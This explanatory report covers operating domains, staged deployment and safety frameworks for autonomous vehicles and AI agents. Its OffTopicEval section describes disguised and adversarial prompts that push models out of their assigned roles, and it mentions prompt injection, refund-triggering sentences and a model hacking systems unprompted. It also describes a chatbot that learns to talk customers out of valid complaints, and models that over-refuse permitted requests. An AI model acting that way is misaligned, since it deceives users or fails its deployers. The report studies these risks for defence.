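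Wiesbrock proposes describing such a domain by dividing it into classes and giving each class a probability. For example, if 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, then 1/7 of the test pictures should show black dogs. Railways have far too many combinations of conditions for anyone to fill in every probability by hand, so Wiesbrock's method requires only the frequency of each condition and a description of how conditions affect one another, such as that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. Testers can then draw random scenarios from the model or reweight old test results to match it.

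Reweighting can't correct for a class nobody tested or a parameter the author left out. An ordinary written domain also can't correct for a missing parameter. Ideally, the author would keep dividing classes until the system fails equally often throughout each one, but Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice. He found that even a rough statistical model gave better results than covering combinations evenly.

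An average can also hide an unacceptable failure rate for one group. Suppose a train may fail to detect at most one in 100 million people on the track. In Wiesbrock's example, it fails to detect one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million and the train passes the test, although it fails to detect people with dark skin 200 times as often. A fair test needs a separate limit for each group and enough trials with each group to check it.

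Waymo's operating record is limited in similar ways. Its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and comes from cities where it hardly ever snows, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. Clubic reports that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall but 4% more often in Austin. The Austin difference is small and may be due to chance, but it could not have been predicted from the average in other cities.

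Testing with real users avoids some of this work because the users supply their own distribution of questions or journeys. That distribution is the right one only if later users behave like the early ones. A developer who cites a clean record to justify a wider limit still has to say which users and conditions produced that record.

### Carrying confidence from one stage to the next

The simple bound leaves out everything engineers knew before testing. Bayesian methods start with a prior probability, meaning how likely a claim seemed beforehand, and update it as results come in. According to Bishop and colleagues, someone already 90% confident that driverless cars were a hundred times safer than Kalra and Paddock's target would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

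A full prior is hard to justify, since an engineer would have to put a probability on every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only one or two probabilities and assumes the worst about everything else. In the simplest version, Bishop and colleagues start with $P$, the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. After a period of operation without a mishap, the probability of getting through another period $k$ times as long is at least

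$$R = \min_{0 \le x \le 1} \frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,x}$$

where $x$ is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first period. If $x$ is close to 0, the fault would probably have shown itself already. If $x$ is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it will probably stay hidden. The worst case lies in between. With $P = 0.92$ and $k = 5$, the minimum falls at about $x = 0.69$ and gives $R = 0.95$. So a mine that was 92% sure of its driverless lorries, and has run them for a year without a mishap, can be 95% confident about the next five years. Bishop and colleagues call this period the confidence horizon.

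| Future operation, as a multiple of the past | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Operating experience helps most when a company extends operation by short periods. To be 95% confident that the system will run without incidents for another period as long as the last one, the company needs a prior of 82%. For a period 100 times as long, it needs a prior of 95%, so the clean record adds almost nothing to its confidence.

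The horizon is an amount of driving, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. Suppose five vehicles run for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, without a mishap. With $k = 5$ the horizon is five times that, or 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to drive that much, but if the company adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will do it in about ten months. The horizon keeps moving outwards as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues show that adding three vehicles a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the horizon above 15 months throughout. A regulator could use this method to set the size of each stage.

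The assumptions are demanding. A 92% chance of having no dangerous fault might be plausible for a simple safety monitor on a factory crane, but Bishop and colleagues don't expect it for cars on public roads, and it would be even less plausible for a general chatbot. They also offer a weaker premise, that the failure rate is probably below some small value, but then the forecast can never improve on that value. If engineers start from one in 1,000, the forecast will still be one in 1,000 after a billion clean uses, unless they find other evidence. The system and its use also have to stay the same, and a single mishap wipes out all the accumulated confidence. Strigini, one of Bishop's co-authors, agrees in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, that the assumption of no change is normally wrong. He adds that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily"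 on the confidence people can have before it. This method therefore needs advance analysis to supply the prior.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues relax the requirement that conditions stay the same. They suppose that assessors are 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that the new season is no worse than the old one. The car then completes 200 scenarios in the new season without a failure. If the assessors ignore the old season, they can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 1,000. If they include 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season, that figure rises to at least 89.9%. Those 1,000 old scenarios raise confidence only about as much as 120 more new ones would, and each further old scenario adds less.

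A stronger belief that the new domain is no worse has a larger effect. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, looked at a move from one city to another. With 99% confidence that the second city was no worse, a range of results from the first made testing in the second unnecessary. A still longer clean record in the first city was "too good to be true", because the safer that city looks, the harder it is for the second to match it. An assessor whose 99% confidence is misplaced would skip the tests that could have revealed the mistake.

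A long record without failures in one place can mislead if the trips aren't independent. A car may complete a thousand trips in a row without failure because each trip closely resembles the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when independence is in doubt, confidence can eventually fall as the record without failures grows.

The log also needs to record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to override a car's driving plan. Four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four needless interventions or four missed dangers. The paper shows that an assessor whose log gives only the total can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious. It is also hard to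 tell whether the monitor needed to brake, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

With a language model, developers can learn something even from a test it passes. They can ask the same question many times and measure how often the model gives a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, calls this the question's elicitation probability. A question that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will probably look safe in a single trial, but the repeated trials show that the model isn't far from failing.

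Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst question will be in a much larger set. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of the number of questions on the other axis. If the line holds, then each time the number of questions grows tenfold, $-\ln p$ for the worst question shrinks by the same factor. Here is an invented example:

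| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The exponent of ten falls by a third each time, from 6 to 4, then to 2.7 and 1.8. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no failures, and could use the $3/n$ rule to calculate a bound, but would have no sign that much worse questions were coming.

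The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 questions and deployments of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000. The method underestimated the truth 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they give developers a false sense of security.

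Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers. In a smaller experiment with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time when the worst question would succeed in more than half of attempts. Jones and colleagues also found that the combined risk can be high even when no single question is very dangerous. For example, a million questions that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer would produce about ten harmful answers.

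The method assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions in deployment. Attackers who adapt their questions to what works would break that assumption, as would users who find new uses for the model. The largest deployment the researchers could check was a thousand times the size of its evaluation set, whereas a popular model may answer billions of questions a day. They expect the line to continue that far but haven't shown that it does. Unlike the $3/n$ rule, which guarantees 95% confidence when its assumptions hold, this method gives a forecast with a known record of errors. It seems more useful for deciding whether to take the next step than for proving that a large step is safe.

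### Widening and narrowing a deployment

Staged deployment means widening the domain or the number of users gradually, with each step depending on results from the last. A developer might first give a software agent to 100 volunteers who approve every payment, then let it make small payments alone, then open it to the public. This works as a safety measure only if the developer can narrow the domain again. O'Brien and colleagues call the ways of doing this "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups.

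| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block people who misuse the model, or admit only approved customers |
| Rate limits | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of applications |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter dangerous outputs, or stop users from retraining the model |
| Use-case restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes uses, or cut off web browsing and other tools |
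| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market, switch it off or delete it |

The first four are operating-domain limits on users, tasks or powers. Developers can combine them to avoid a full withdrawal. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, making it practical to run the model as an agent. Some users run it in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, then identifies the attackers and adds more tracking before raising the cap again. Waymo used a similar partial restriction when it paused freeway trips in May 2026.

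O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide beforehand what will trigger each correction and who can order it. Some triggers should be automatic, in case a failure develops too quickly for people to meet and decide what to do. Customers also need a fallback, because a sudden shutdown could break the services they have built on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on them. Withdrawing a model after two years could itself cause serious harm, and the company would have a strong financial reason to delay.

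### Who pays for the learning

The main objection is that the public bears the risk while the flaws are being found. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that using crash-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased releases have the same problem. He concludes in the summary of *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) that safety testing without a driver in the car is unsafe. He would instead build confidence in the safety case. A company would then widen its domain when its argument for safety had become stronger, and an absence of crashes so far would not be enough.

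Supporters of staged deployment reply that a company can size each stage to cap the expected harm. After $n$ clean uses, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so a stage of $N$ uses should produce no more than $3N/n$ failures on average. If the company accepts at most $H$ expected failures, the largest stage is

$$N = \frac{Hn}{3}$$

With 10,000 clean test conversations and $H = 1$, the first stage can have 3,333 conversations. If that stage is also clean, the next can have 4,444. The company would need about 20 clean stages before it could run a million conversations with at most one expected failure. If the failures were trivial and the company accepted 300 expected failures, the first stage could have a million conversations. A company that relied on hazard analysis alone would also expose the public to area 3, possibly all at once.

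This is a good reply for failures that are limited in size, quick to appear and roughly independent, such as a delivery robot blocking a pavement. It fails if a single failure could be catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people is an expected ten deaths, even if only one customer is using the system. It also fails when the harm appears after the stage has ended. If a chatbot's bad advice takes six months to hurt someone, the company will see no harm during a one-month stage and will expand.

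Small deployment stages can miss failures that depend on scale or on rare events, such as a power cut that stops much of a robotaxi fleet at once. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it in all the copies on the same day. Failures may then average below the cap over many years but far exceed it on a single day.

A cap on total harm doesn't control who is harmed. The blog post *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that companies need to address "risk hot-spots" as well as average safety. A fleet could stay within its cap while most of its collisions involve people in wheelchairs. The company can set separate caps for particular groups, but only for groups it has thought of.

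The reply also assumes that the developer can stop. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposal because a developer can't enforce restrictions on copies that other people control. If a serious flaw appears after a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the company can warn users and publish a corrected version, but anyone who kept the old one can go on using it.

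## The case for extending operating domains to systems that act through words, data and decisions

A developer can widen a system's operating domain in stages only if the system starts with one, and a general-purpose language model usually doesn't. The same model may write a wedding speech, summarise a blood test and approve a refund, and its developer may not have had any of these uses in mind. Supporters of written domains want whoever deploys a model to choose a use, state the conditions for it and assess the risk of that use alone.

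### One use at a time

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf made this argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf observes that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering where it will operate, even though the risk depends on the setting. A model that gets one date in a hundred wrong might do little harm in a pub quiz, but the same error rate in a hospital's appointment system could delay someone's treatment. An assessor who doesn't specify how a system will be used has to consider every setting where it might operate, and Khlaaf argues that there are too many to assess in practice.

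Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. They have no standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle for every domain, and she thinks demanding the equivalent for AI would be unproductive. A company that wants to use a model in several fields would need a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

The analogy with aircraft supports writing an operating domain for a language model, but it makes keeping to one look easier than it is. Physics sets some of an aircraft's limits, while the deployer of a language model has to build nearly all of them. A bank's chatbot, for example, may well act as a homework tutor if a customer asks.

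Khlaaf also objects to calling a system safe because it does what its designers intended. In her driving example, the designers require a car to get into the right lane for a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross into a lane if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A chatbot can also cause harm while meeting its specification. If a bank rewards its chatbot for short conversations, the chatbot may learn to talk customers out of valid complaints.

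### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf replaces the roads and weather of a vehicle's domain with five categories. The last column below applies them to an invented bank chatbot.

| Category | What it covers | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as finance, health, law or education | Does the chatbot only explain fees, or does it also discuss loans? |
| Users and agents | End users, people whom the data describe, data labellers, and people who supervise or correct the system | Can the employee who reviews a refund realistically refuse it? |
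| Vector | The part of the system through which a problem enters or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data or an interface | Could a customer's message contain instructions that the model obeys? |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race, religion and others | Does it serve customers with poor English as well as the rest? |
| Assets | Computing power, data, tools, system components, staff, money and physical property | Could someone use it to drain the refund budget? |

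Assessors specify the application, go through the other categories and record each hazard with its trigger and possible effects. In one of Khlaaf's entries, a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers in people with non-white skin because its training data include too few of them. In another, a calculation error sets a self-driving car's speed limit to an undefined number, and the car accelerates out of control. In a third, a data labeler suffers lasting distress from reading hateful text about their own gender identity.

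That last person may never use the finished product, so Khlaaf's domain covers much more than the operating conditions in SAE's definition. It works best as a checklist for finding hazards, and it sets no limits by itself. For example, ticking "finance" as the chatbot's field does not limit how much money it may move.

The checklist is also long. For a single application, Khlaaf's eight kinds of user, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset give more than 1,000 combinations, not counting vectors. Assessors have to decide which ones deserve attention, and they can still miss a hazard that fits none of the categories. Khlaaf expects organisations to add categories of their own.

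Each hazard then gets a code for its severity and frequency. Khlaaf adapts a scale from an American military safety standard so that it covers non-physical harm:

| Severity | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or the loss of a major system |
| 2, critical | Manipulation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; serious errors affecting many people |
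| 3, major | Injury or serious errors affecting a few people |
| 4, minor | Errors that cause no long-term harm |

Frequency runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf gives the example of a language model whose biased answers harm some groups more than others. She rates the severity as critical (2) and the frequency as occasional (C), so the risk is coded 2C. The team adds a safeguard, works out the new code and repeats the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

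A team can often judge a hazard's severity by thinking through what would happen. Estimating its frequency is much harder, and Khlaaf's paper leaves that out of scope. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers can't work out a failure rate from the design. In her example, "occasional" means between one in 1,000 and one in ten. By the $3/n$ rule, the bank would need 3,000 test conversations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a hazard is rarer than one in 1,000.

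### A domain for a bank's agent

Suppose the bank now wants an agent that can act on accounts as well as talk about them. The figures in this domain are invented.

| Entry | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Explain charges, block a lost card, refund an overdraft fee; no advice on loans or investments | The model's instructions and a topic filter |
| Customers | Adults with a personal account who have logged in | The login system |
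| Data | The customer's own transactions from the past 12 months | Database permissions |
| Tools | Read the account, block a card, refund a fee, call a colleague | The agent has no access to other tools |
| Transaction size | €50 per refund | The payment system |
| Rate | One refund per customer per month and 200 a day in total | The payment system |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., when staff can take over | A timer |
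| Hand-over to a person | Suspected fraud, bereavement, money trouble, two failed answers, or the customer's request | Mostly the model's judgment |
| Expiry | Any change of model, tools or instructions | The release process |

The limits of 200 refunds a day and €50 per refund cap the loss from wrongful refunds at €10,000 a day. If a customer finds a sentence that always produces a refund and posts it online, the bank loses no more than that before the next morning. Without the daily limit, 20,000 customers could use the sentence on the same day and cost the bank €1 million. The limit has to apply to all copies of the agent together because the same sentence would work on every copy.

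The bank can set this limit without knowing how often the model fails. It only needs to decide how much it can afford to lose, and its records of past refunds will show whether €50 is enough for most customers. This partly makes up for the missing half of Khlaaf's index, because a cap on the damage holds however often the model fails. This is also the clearest case of a sensible limit that a bank could set before any incident.

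If a computer fault mistakenly charges 5,000 customers in one day, the cap will let the agent correct only 200 of the charges, leaving staff to correct the other 4,800. The cap also covers only money that the agent moves, so it would not protect customers who lose their savings because they believed a wrong answer about a suspicious payment.

### Profiles for financial agents

A more detailed scheme for such agents appeared in September 2026 as a working draft. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document for each agent that a financial institution runs. The lead author, Mike Hsu, used to head the US agency that supervises national banks. The document makes a claim with five parts:

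$$S = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

Here $T$ is how much the agent does without a person, $O$ is its operational design domain, $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and $C$ is the set of controls around it. The claim is that the agent works reliably within those bounds. The claim no longer applies once the agent goes outside any of them.

Hsu and colleagues define $O$ more narrowly than Khlaaf does. It covers the use, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure, while autonomy, actions and controls have their own entries. They list 52 candidate uses in nine business lines, from mortgage origination to margin calls, and expect the list to grow. They count customer-service chat, complaint handling and dispute resolution as separate uses. The invented bank agent might do all three, so even this modest agent may need several domains or a carefully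 written combination. The list supports Khlaaf's view that nobody could assess a general model for everything, since one industry alone has dozens of uses.

The draft sorts actions into 12 classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a record has no side effects, and a manager can discard a draft email. A message to a customer is hard to take back, and a transfer of funds counts as irreversible. Considering the action alone, Hsu and colleagues rate an unsupervised read-only agent as less risky than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval. This comparison does not cover read-only agents with access to sensitive data. The bank agent's refunds fall into the irreversible class, which is a good reason to keep them small.

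Autonomy has five tiers. At tier 2, a person approves every material action. At tier 3, the agent handles the task and asks for help when it is uncertain, as the bank agent does. At tier 4, the agent acts without real-time approval and must be able to reach a tested safe state by itself.

Hsu and colleagues assign an agent to a tier according to what people do in practice. If the log shows that reviewers approve everything within seconds, an agent that officially needs approval moves from tier 2 to tier 3. A bank can test its reviewers by inserting wrong but harmless proposals, blocking them before they take effect and counting how many the reviewers catch. These checks guard against a common weakness of written domains, which is that they can list a human safeguard that has become a formality.

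There are three levels of evidence for a profile. At the lowest level, software compiles the profile from the bank's own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. At the middle level the bank tests the agent, and at the highest an independent assessor does. A profile's overall level is the lowest among its four axes, so thorough tests of the agent's actions can't make up for an unchecked claim about its autonomy. In the draft's worked examples, a profile is valid for one month, or until a material change to the model, tools or controls.

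Writing a profile for every agent could mean a lot of paperwork. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. Hsu and colleagues suggest giving such a platform its own profile, with a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. The agents' profiles would inherit the platform's controls, and most could be drawn directly from its records. But a breach of the ceiling would invalidate all the agents' profiles.

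The scheme is still a proposal, with no results from real banks. Hsu and colleagues want to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. The scheme also leaves out fairness, so a bank that used it alone could miss the hazards related to protected characteristics that Khlaaf raises. No American rule currently fills the gap. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk.

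### Limits that regulators already require

Securities regulators have required operating-domain limits for one kind of non-physical system for years. Before an investment firm in the EU deploys a trading algorithm, it must set limits on:

- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions it may build up
- the number of trading venues it sends orders to

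This rule has applied since 3 January 2018, and the United Kingdom retained it after leaving the EU, according to Better Regulation's *Controlled deployment of algorithms* (2020).

The rule contains no figures. The European Commission explains that a firm should set "cautious limits" and monitor the algorithm more intensively, so that it performs as expected in real markets. The rule therefore combines a limit set in advance with learning from operation.

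People who argue for such limits usually cite the American firm Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, it was running new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained an old function. That day's orders reactivated it, and it kept sending orders to the market after customers' requests had been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million.

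A cap on the account's positions would have limited the damage from any fault that made the system trade too much, so an analyst didn't need to foresee the forgotten function. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that Knight had assigned the account a limit of $2 million but had not linked the account to automated controls on the firm's exposure. The account ended up with positions worth more than $6 billion. American rules already required controls on orders before they reached the market. Knight's loss is therefore better evidence for enforcing limits than for writing them down.

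Europe has had a similar experience. A flash crash hit Nordic markets in 2022, four years after the EU rule took effect. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* reports that European regulators responded in 2024 with a joint review of firms' pre-trade controls. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, followed up on the findings with a briefing for national supervisors. The briefing lists pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing as areas where supervision had differed between countries, and touches on AI in trading (ESMA, 2026). It is not binding, and it clarifies the existing rules without replacing them.

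Trading limits suit the bank agent's refunds well because both concern amounts that a computer can count. They help less with its conversations. Each order from a trading algorithm has a price and a quantity, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a sentence about mortgages amounts to advice.

The EU AI Act describes a system's domain in words, as its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material count as evidence of that purpose, so a provider can't describe a narrow domain in the manual and advertise a broad one. For high-risk systems, providers must assess the risks of the intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that can be expected from people or other systems.

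The second duty goes further than a vehicle's ODD, which mainly requires the car to notice that it has left its domain and stop. The bank would have to consider customers who ask its agent whether they can afford a loan, even though the domain excludes that subject. If the bank began using the agent to judge people's creditworthiness, that use would be high-risk under the Act. A company that repurposes an ordinary system in this way takes on the duties of a provider.

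The definitions have applied since February 2025. The Act originally set most duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026, but a November 2025 proposal would postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Even in full force, the Act requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy, as Hsu and colleagues point out, and it doesn't measure how reliably a particular agent stays within its purpose.

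### Whether a model keeps to its role

The main objection to extending operating domains to language models is that a model may not stay within the boundary. A deployer usually defines the model's role in written instructions, which the model has to interpret, and the user's messages can weaken their effect.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models keep to such instructions. Its 21 roles included a bank helper, a human-resources helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each role had thorough instructions that listed what the agent should and shouldn't do, warned it about attempts to trick it, gave it a standard reply for out-of-scope requests and included examples.

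Each agent then received 50 requests within its role and 3,351 outside it. The outside requests were factual multiple-choice questions from a well-known exam-style test. The researchers also had another model rewrite each question so that it looked like part of the agent's job while asking for the same answer. They tested 20 models with public weights in English, Chinese and Hindi, and a few closed models in English. This is a selection of the English results:

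| Model | Accepted in-scope requests | Refused plain out-of-scope requests | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

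On average, the open models accepted about 92% of in-scope requests and refused about 64% of the plain out-of-scope ones. The paper's introduction gives a figure of only 12% for plain out-of-scope requests that models failed to catch, which doesn't match its own tables. Mistral had good refusal rates, but it also refused more than a quarter of in-scope requests.

Once Llama-3.3 had answered one disguised question as the human-resources helper, its refusal rate for other disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%. A bank could respond by ending a conversation at the first sign of trouble, but it would need a way to detect that sign.

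Some models improved a great deal when each user message was followed by a reminder to forget the text above and focus on their instructions. Llama-3.3 refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of in-scope requests. But the same reminder cut Gemma-3 (27B)'s acceptance of in-scope requests from 74% to 37%, so a deployer would have to test this fix on its own model.

These results give reason to doubt written instructions, but they don't measure harm. A banking assistant that answers a geography question wastes only a little computing time. Lei and colleagues think such answers suggest the agent might break more important rules too, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The models are also more than a year old, and the best closed models already did far better than the open ones. Even so, the researchers used an attack, whose details they withheld, to get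 GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer out-of-scope coding requests.

Lei and colleagues cite an Air Canada case as a warning. The airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and a tribunal held the airline liable. The question was entirely within the chatbot's role, so restricting the chatbot to its subject would not have prevented the error.

### Detecting a boundary from inside the model

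A separate detector could check requests before the model answers them. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built one that uses the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in successive layers, and the researchers translated the activity in each layer into a short list of active features, such as one for financial transactions. They then learned, from in-scope examples alone, which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next.

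A request gets a high score if its features follow one another in unusual ways. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the score is the average of

$$-\log p(j \mid i)$$

where $p(j \mid i)$ is the estimated probability that feature $j$ is active in one layer when feature $i$ was active in the layer before. Shaheen and Mendelson average this over all the layers and reject requests above a threshold.

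The method separated some very different subjects well. The researchers trained it on posts from internet newsgroups and set the threshold to catch 95% of outside texts. When the outside texts were one set of short reasoning exercises, it wrongly rejected only 3% of newsgroup posts. When they were film reviews, it wrongly rejected 62% of the posts with a 2-billion-parameter model and 34% with a 9-billion-parameter one.

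A bank needs much finer distinctions. In a test on 150 narrow types of request, including banking queries, the detector had to reject 83% of legitimate requests with the smaller model and 48% with the larger one to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests. A rival method, which compares the model with a copy trained on in-scope text, rejected 56% and 64% respectively. No bank could accept any of these rates. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the detector can't tell many different requests apart because they activate the same broad features. It did better with the larger model and might improve further with much larger ones, but the two they tested were small by current standards.

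Sometimes the boundary is unclear. A detector trained on business news accepted an article about a computer maker's quarterly loss, though the dataset labelled it as technology. An employee at the bank would have the same difficulty with a customer who asks whether an overdraft is cheaper than a loan, because the customer is both asking about charges and requesting advice.

### Limits that don't depend on the model's judgment

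Supporters of written domains reply that the most important limits needn't rely on the model to enforce them. If the bank agent has no tool for making payments, a customer who tricks it into promising one still receives no money. The payment system rejects a €500 refund however good the agent's reasons seem.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give this reply an engineering basis. They think it isn't currently feasible to understand a machine-learning component well enough to guarantee its behaviour, so they would trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can check thoroughly. The overall system can then be very dependable even if the AI component isn't. Engineers have long used the same approach for bought-in software of uncertain quality.

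Self-driving cars are a hard case for this approach because a guard that stops a car from hitting a cyclist has to detect the cyclist, which usually requires machine learning. The bank's payment system, by contrast, already records the amount, the account and the number of refunds so far. For limits on money and access, a non-physical system can therefore be easier to guard than a car, which supports extending operating domains to it.

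Past incidents also suggest that agents' permissions matter. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incidents involving out-of-scope actions and found that in 20 of them the environment allowed such an action to take effect.

Whether an action is acceptable can depend on the current situation, so a list of permitted tools isn't enough. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give the example of a care robot that a carer sends to three rooms. The plan may satisfy every policy, but one room has since closed for a medical procedure. They would check the plan against the request and the rules, then check the current situation against the domain, and then monitor each movement. Their domain includes authorisation and privacy as well as physical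 conditions. Within the domain, a further limit sets the agent's autonomy, its permitted tools and the number of steps it may take before a check.

Each layer guards against a different kind of failure, so all three have to work. If each works with 99% probability, the chance that all three work is at least $1 - 3 \times 0.01 = 0.97$, whether or not their failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues offer an untested design and acknowledge that estimating these probabilities for real agents is an open problem.

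Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. Hsu and colleagues describe an operation that no single agent could carry out alone, in which one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it. A bank that checks each agent's permissions separately would miss this, so it has to test the agents together and limit what they may pass to one another.

In the invented bank's domain, hard limits cover the customers, data, tools, transaction size, rate and hours. The restriction on advice and most of the rules for handing over to a person still depend on the model or on a filter that interprets language. The bank could bring both under firm control by replacing free conversation with approved answers, but that would remove much of the reason for using a language model. It could also send every question about fraud or debt to a person, but the agent would first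 have to recognise such questions, and a frightened customer may not use the words "fraud" or "debt".

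## The case for limiting general-purpose models by capability and access

The invented bank could define an operating domain for its agent because it had chosen the agent's job. But the company that trained the underlying model has to decide whether to release it before most of its uses exist, so it can't assess them one at a time as Khlaaf recommends.

Developers of the most capable models therefore limit what a model can do and who may use it. They reason that most uses can't lead to a catastrophe, and that the exceptions require rare abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or designing a pathogen. A developer can test for those abilities without listing every way the model might be used. Even a malicious customer can't do much harm with a model that lacks them. If a model has them, the developer can withhold it, block the dangerous abilities or check who wants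 to use it. Chemical suppliers similarly sell table salt to anyone but ask for a licence for explosives.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written procedure for setting such limits. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The framework relies on capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which the developer must add safeguards or restrict use.

### From a threat to a release decision

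OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up the development of their successors. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the first of two thresholds, High, if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the second, Critical, if it could open up new ones. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

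According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The table shows how the procedure applied to the model. A jailbreak is one or more prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

| Step | What the developer does | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe | An attacker uses the model to break into well-protected systems, or the model does so unprompted |
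| Capability test | Measures the abilities that the scenario requires | Internal evaluations of cyber capabilities |
| Threshold | Compares the results with a stated level | Critical: it can find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step |
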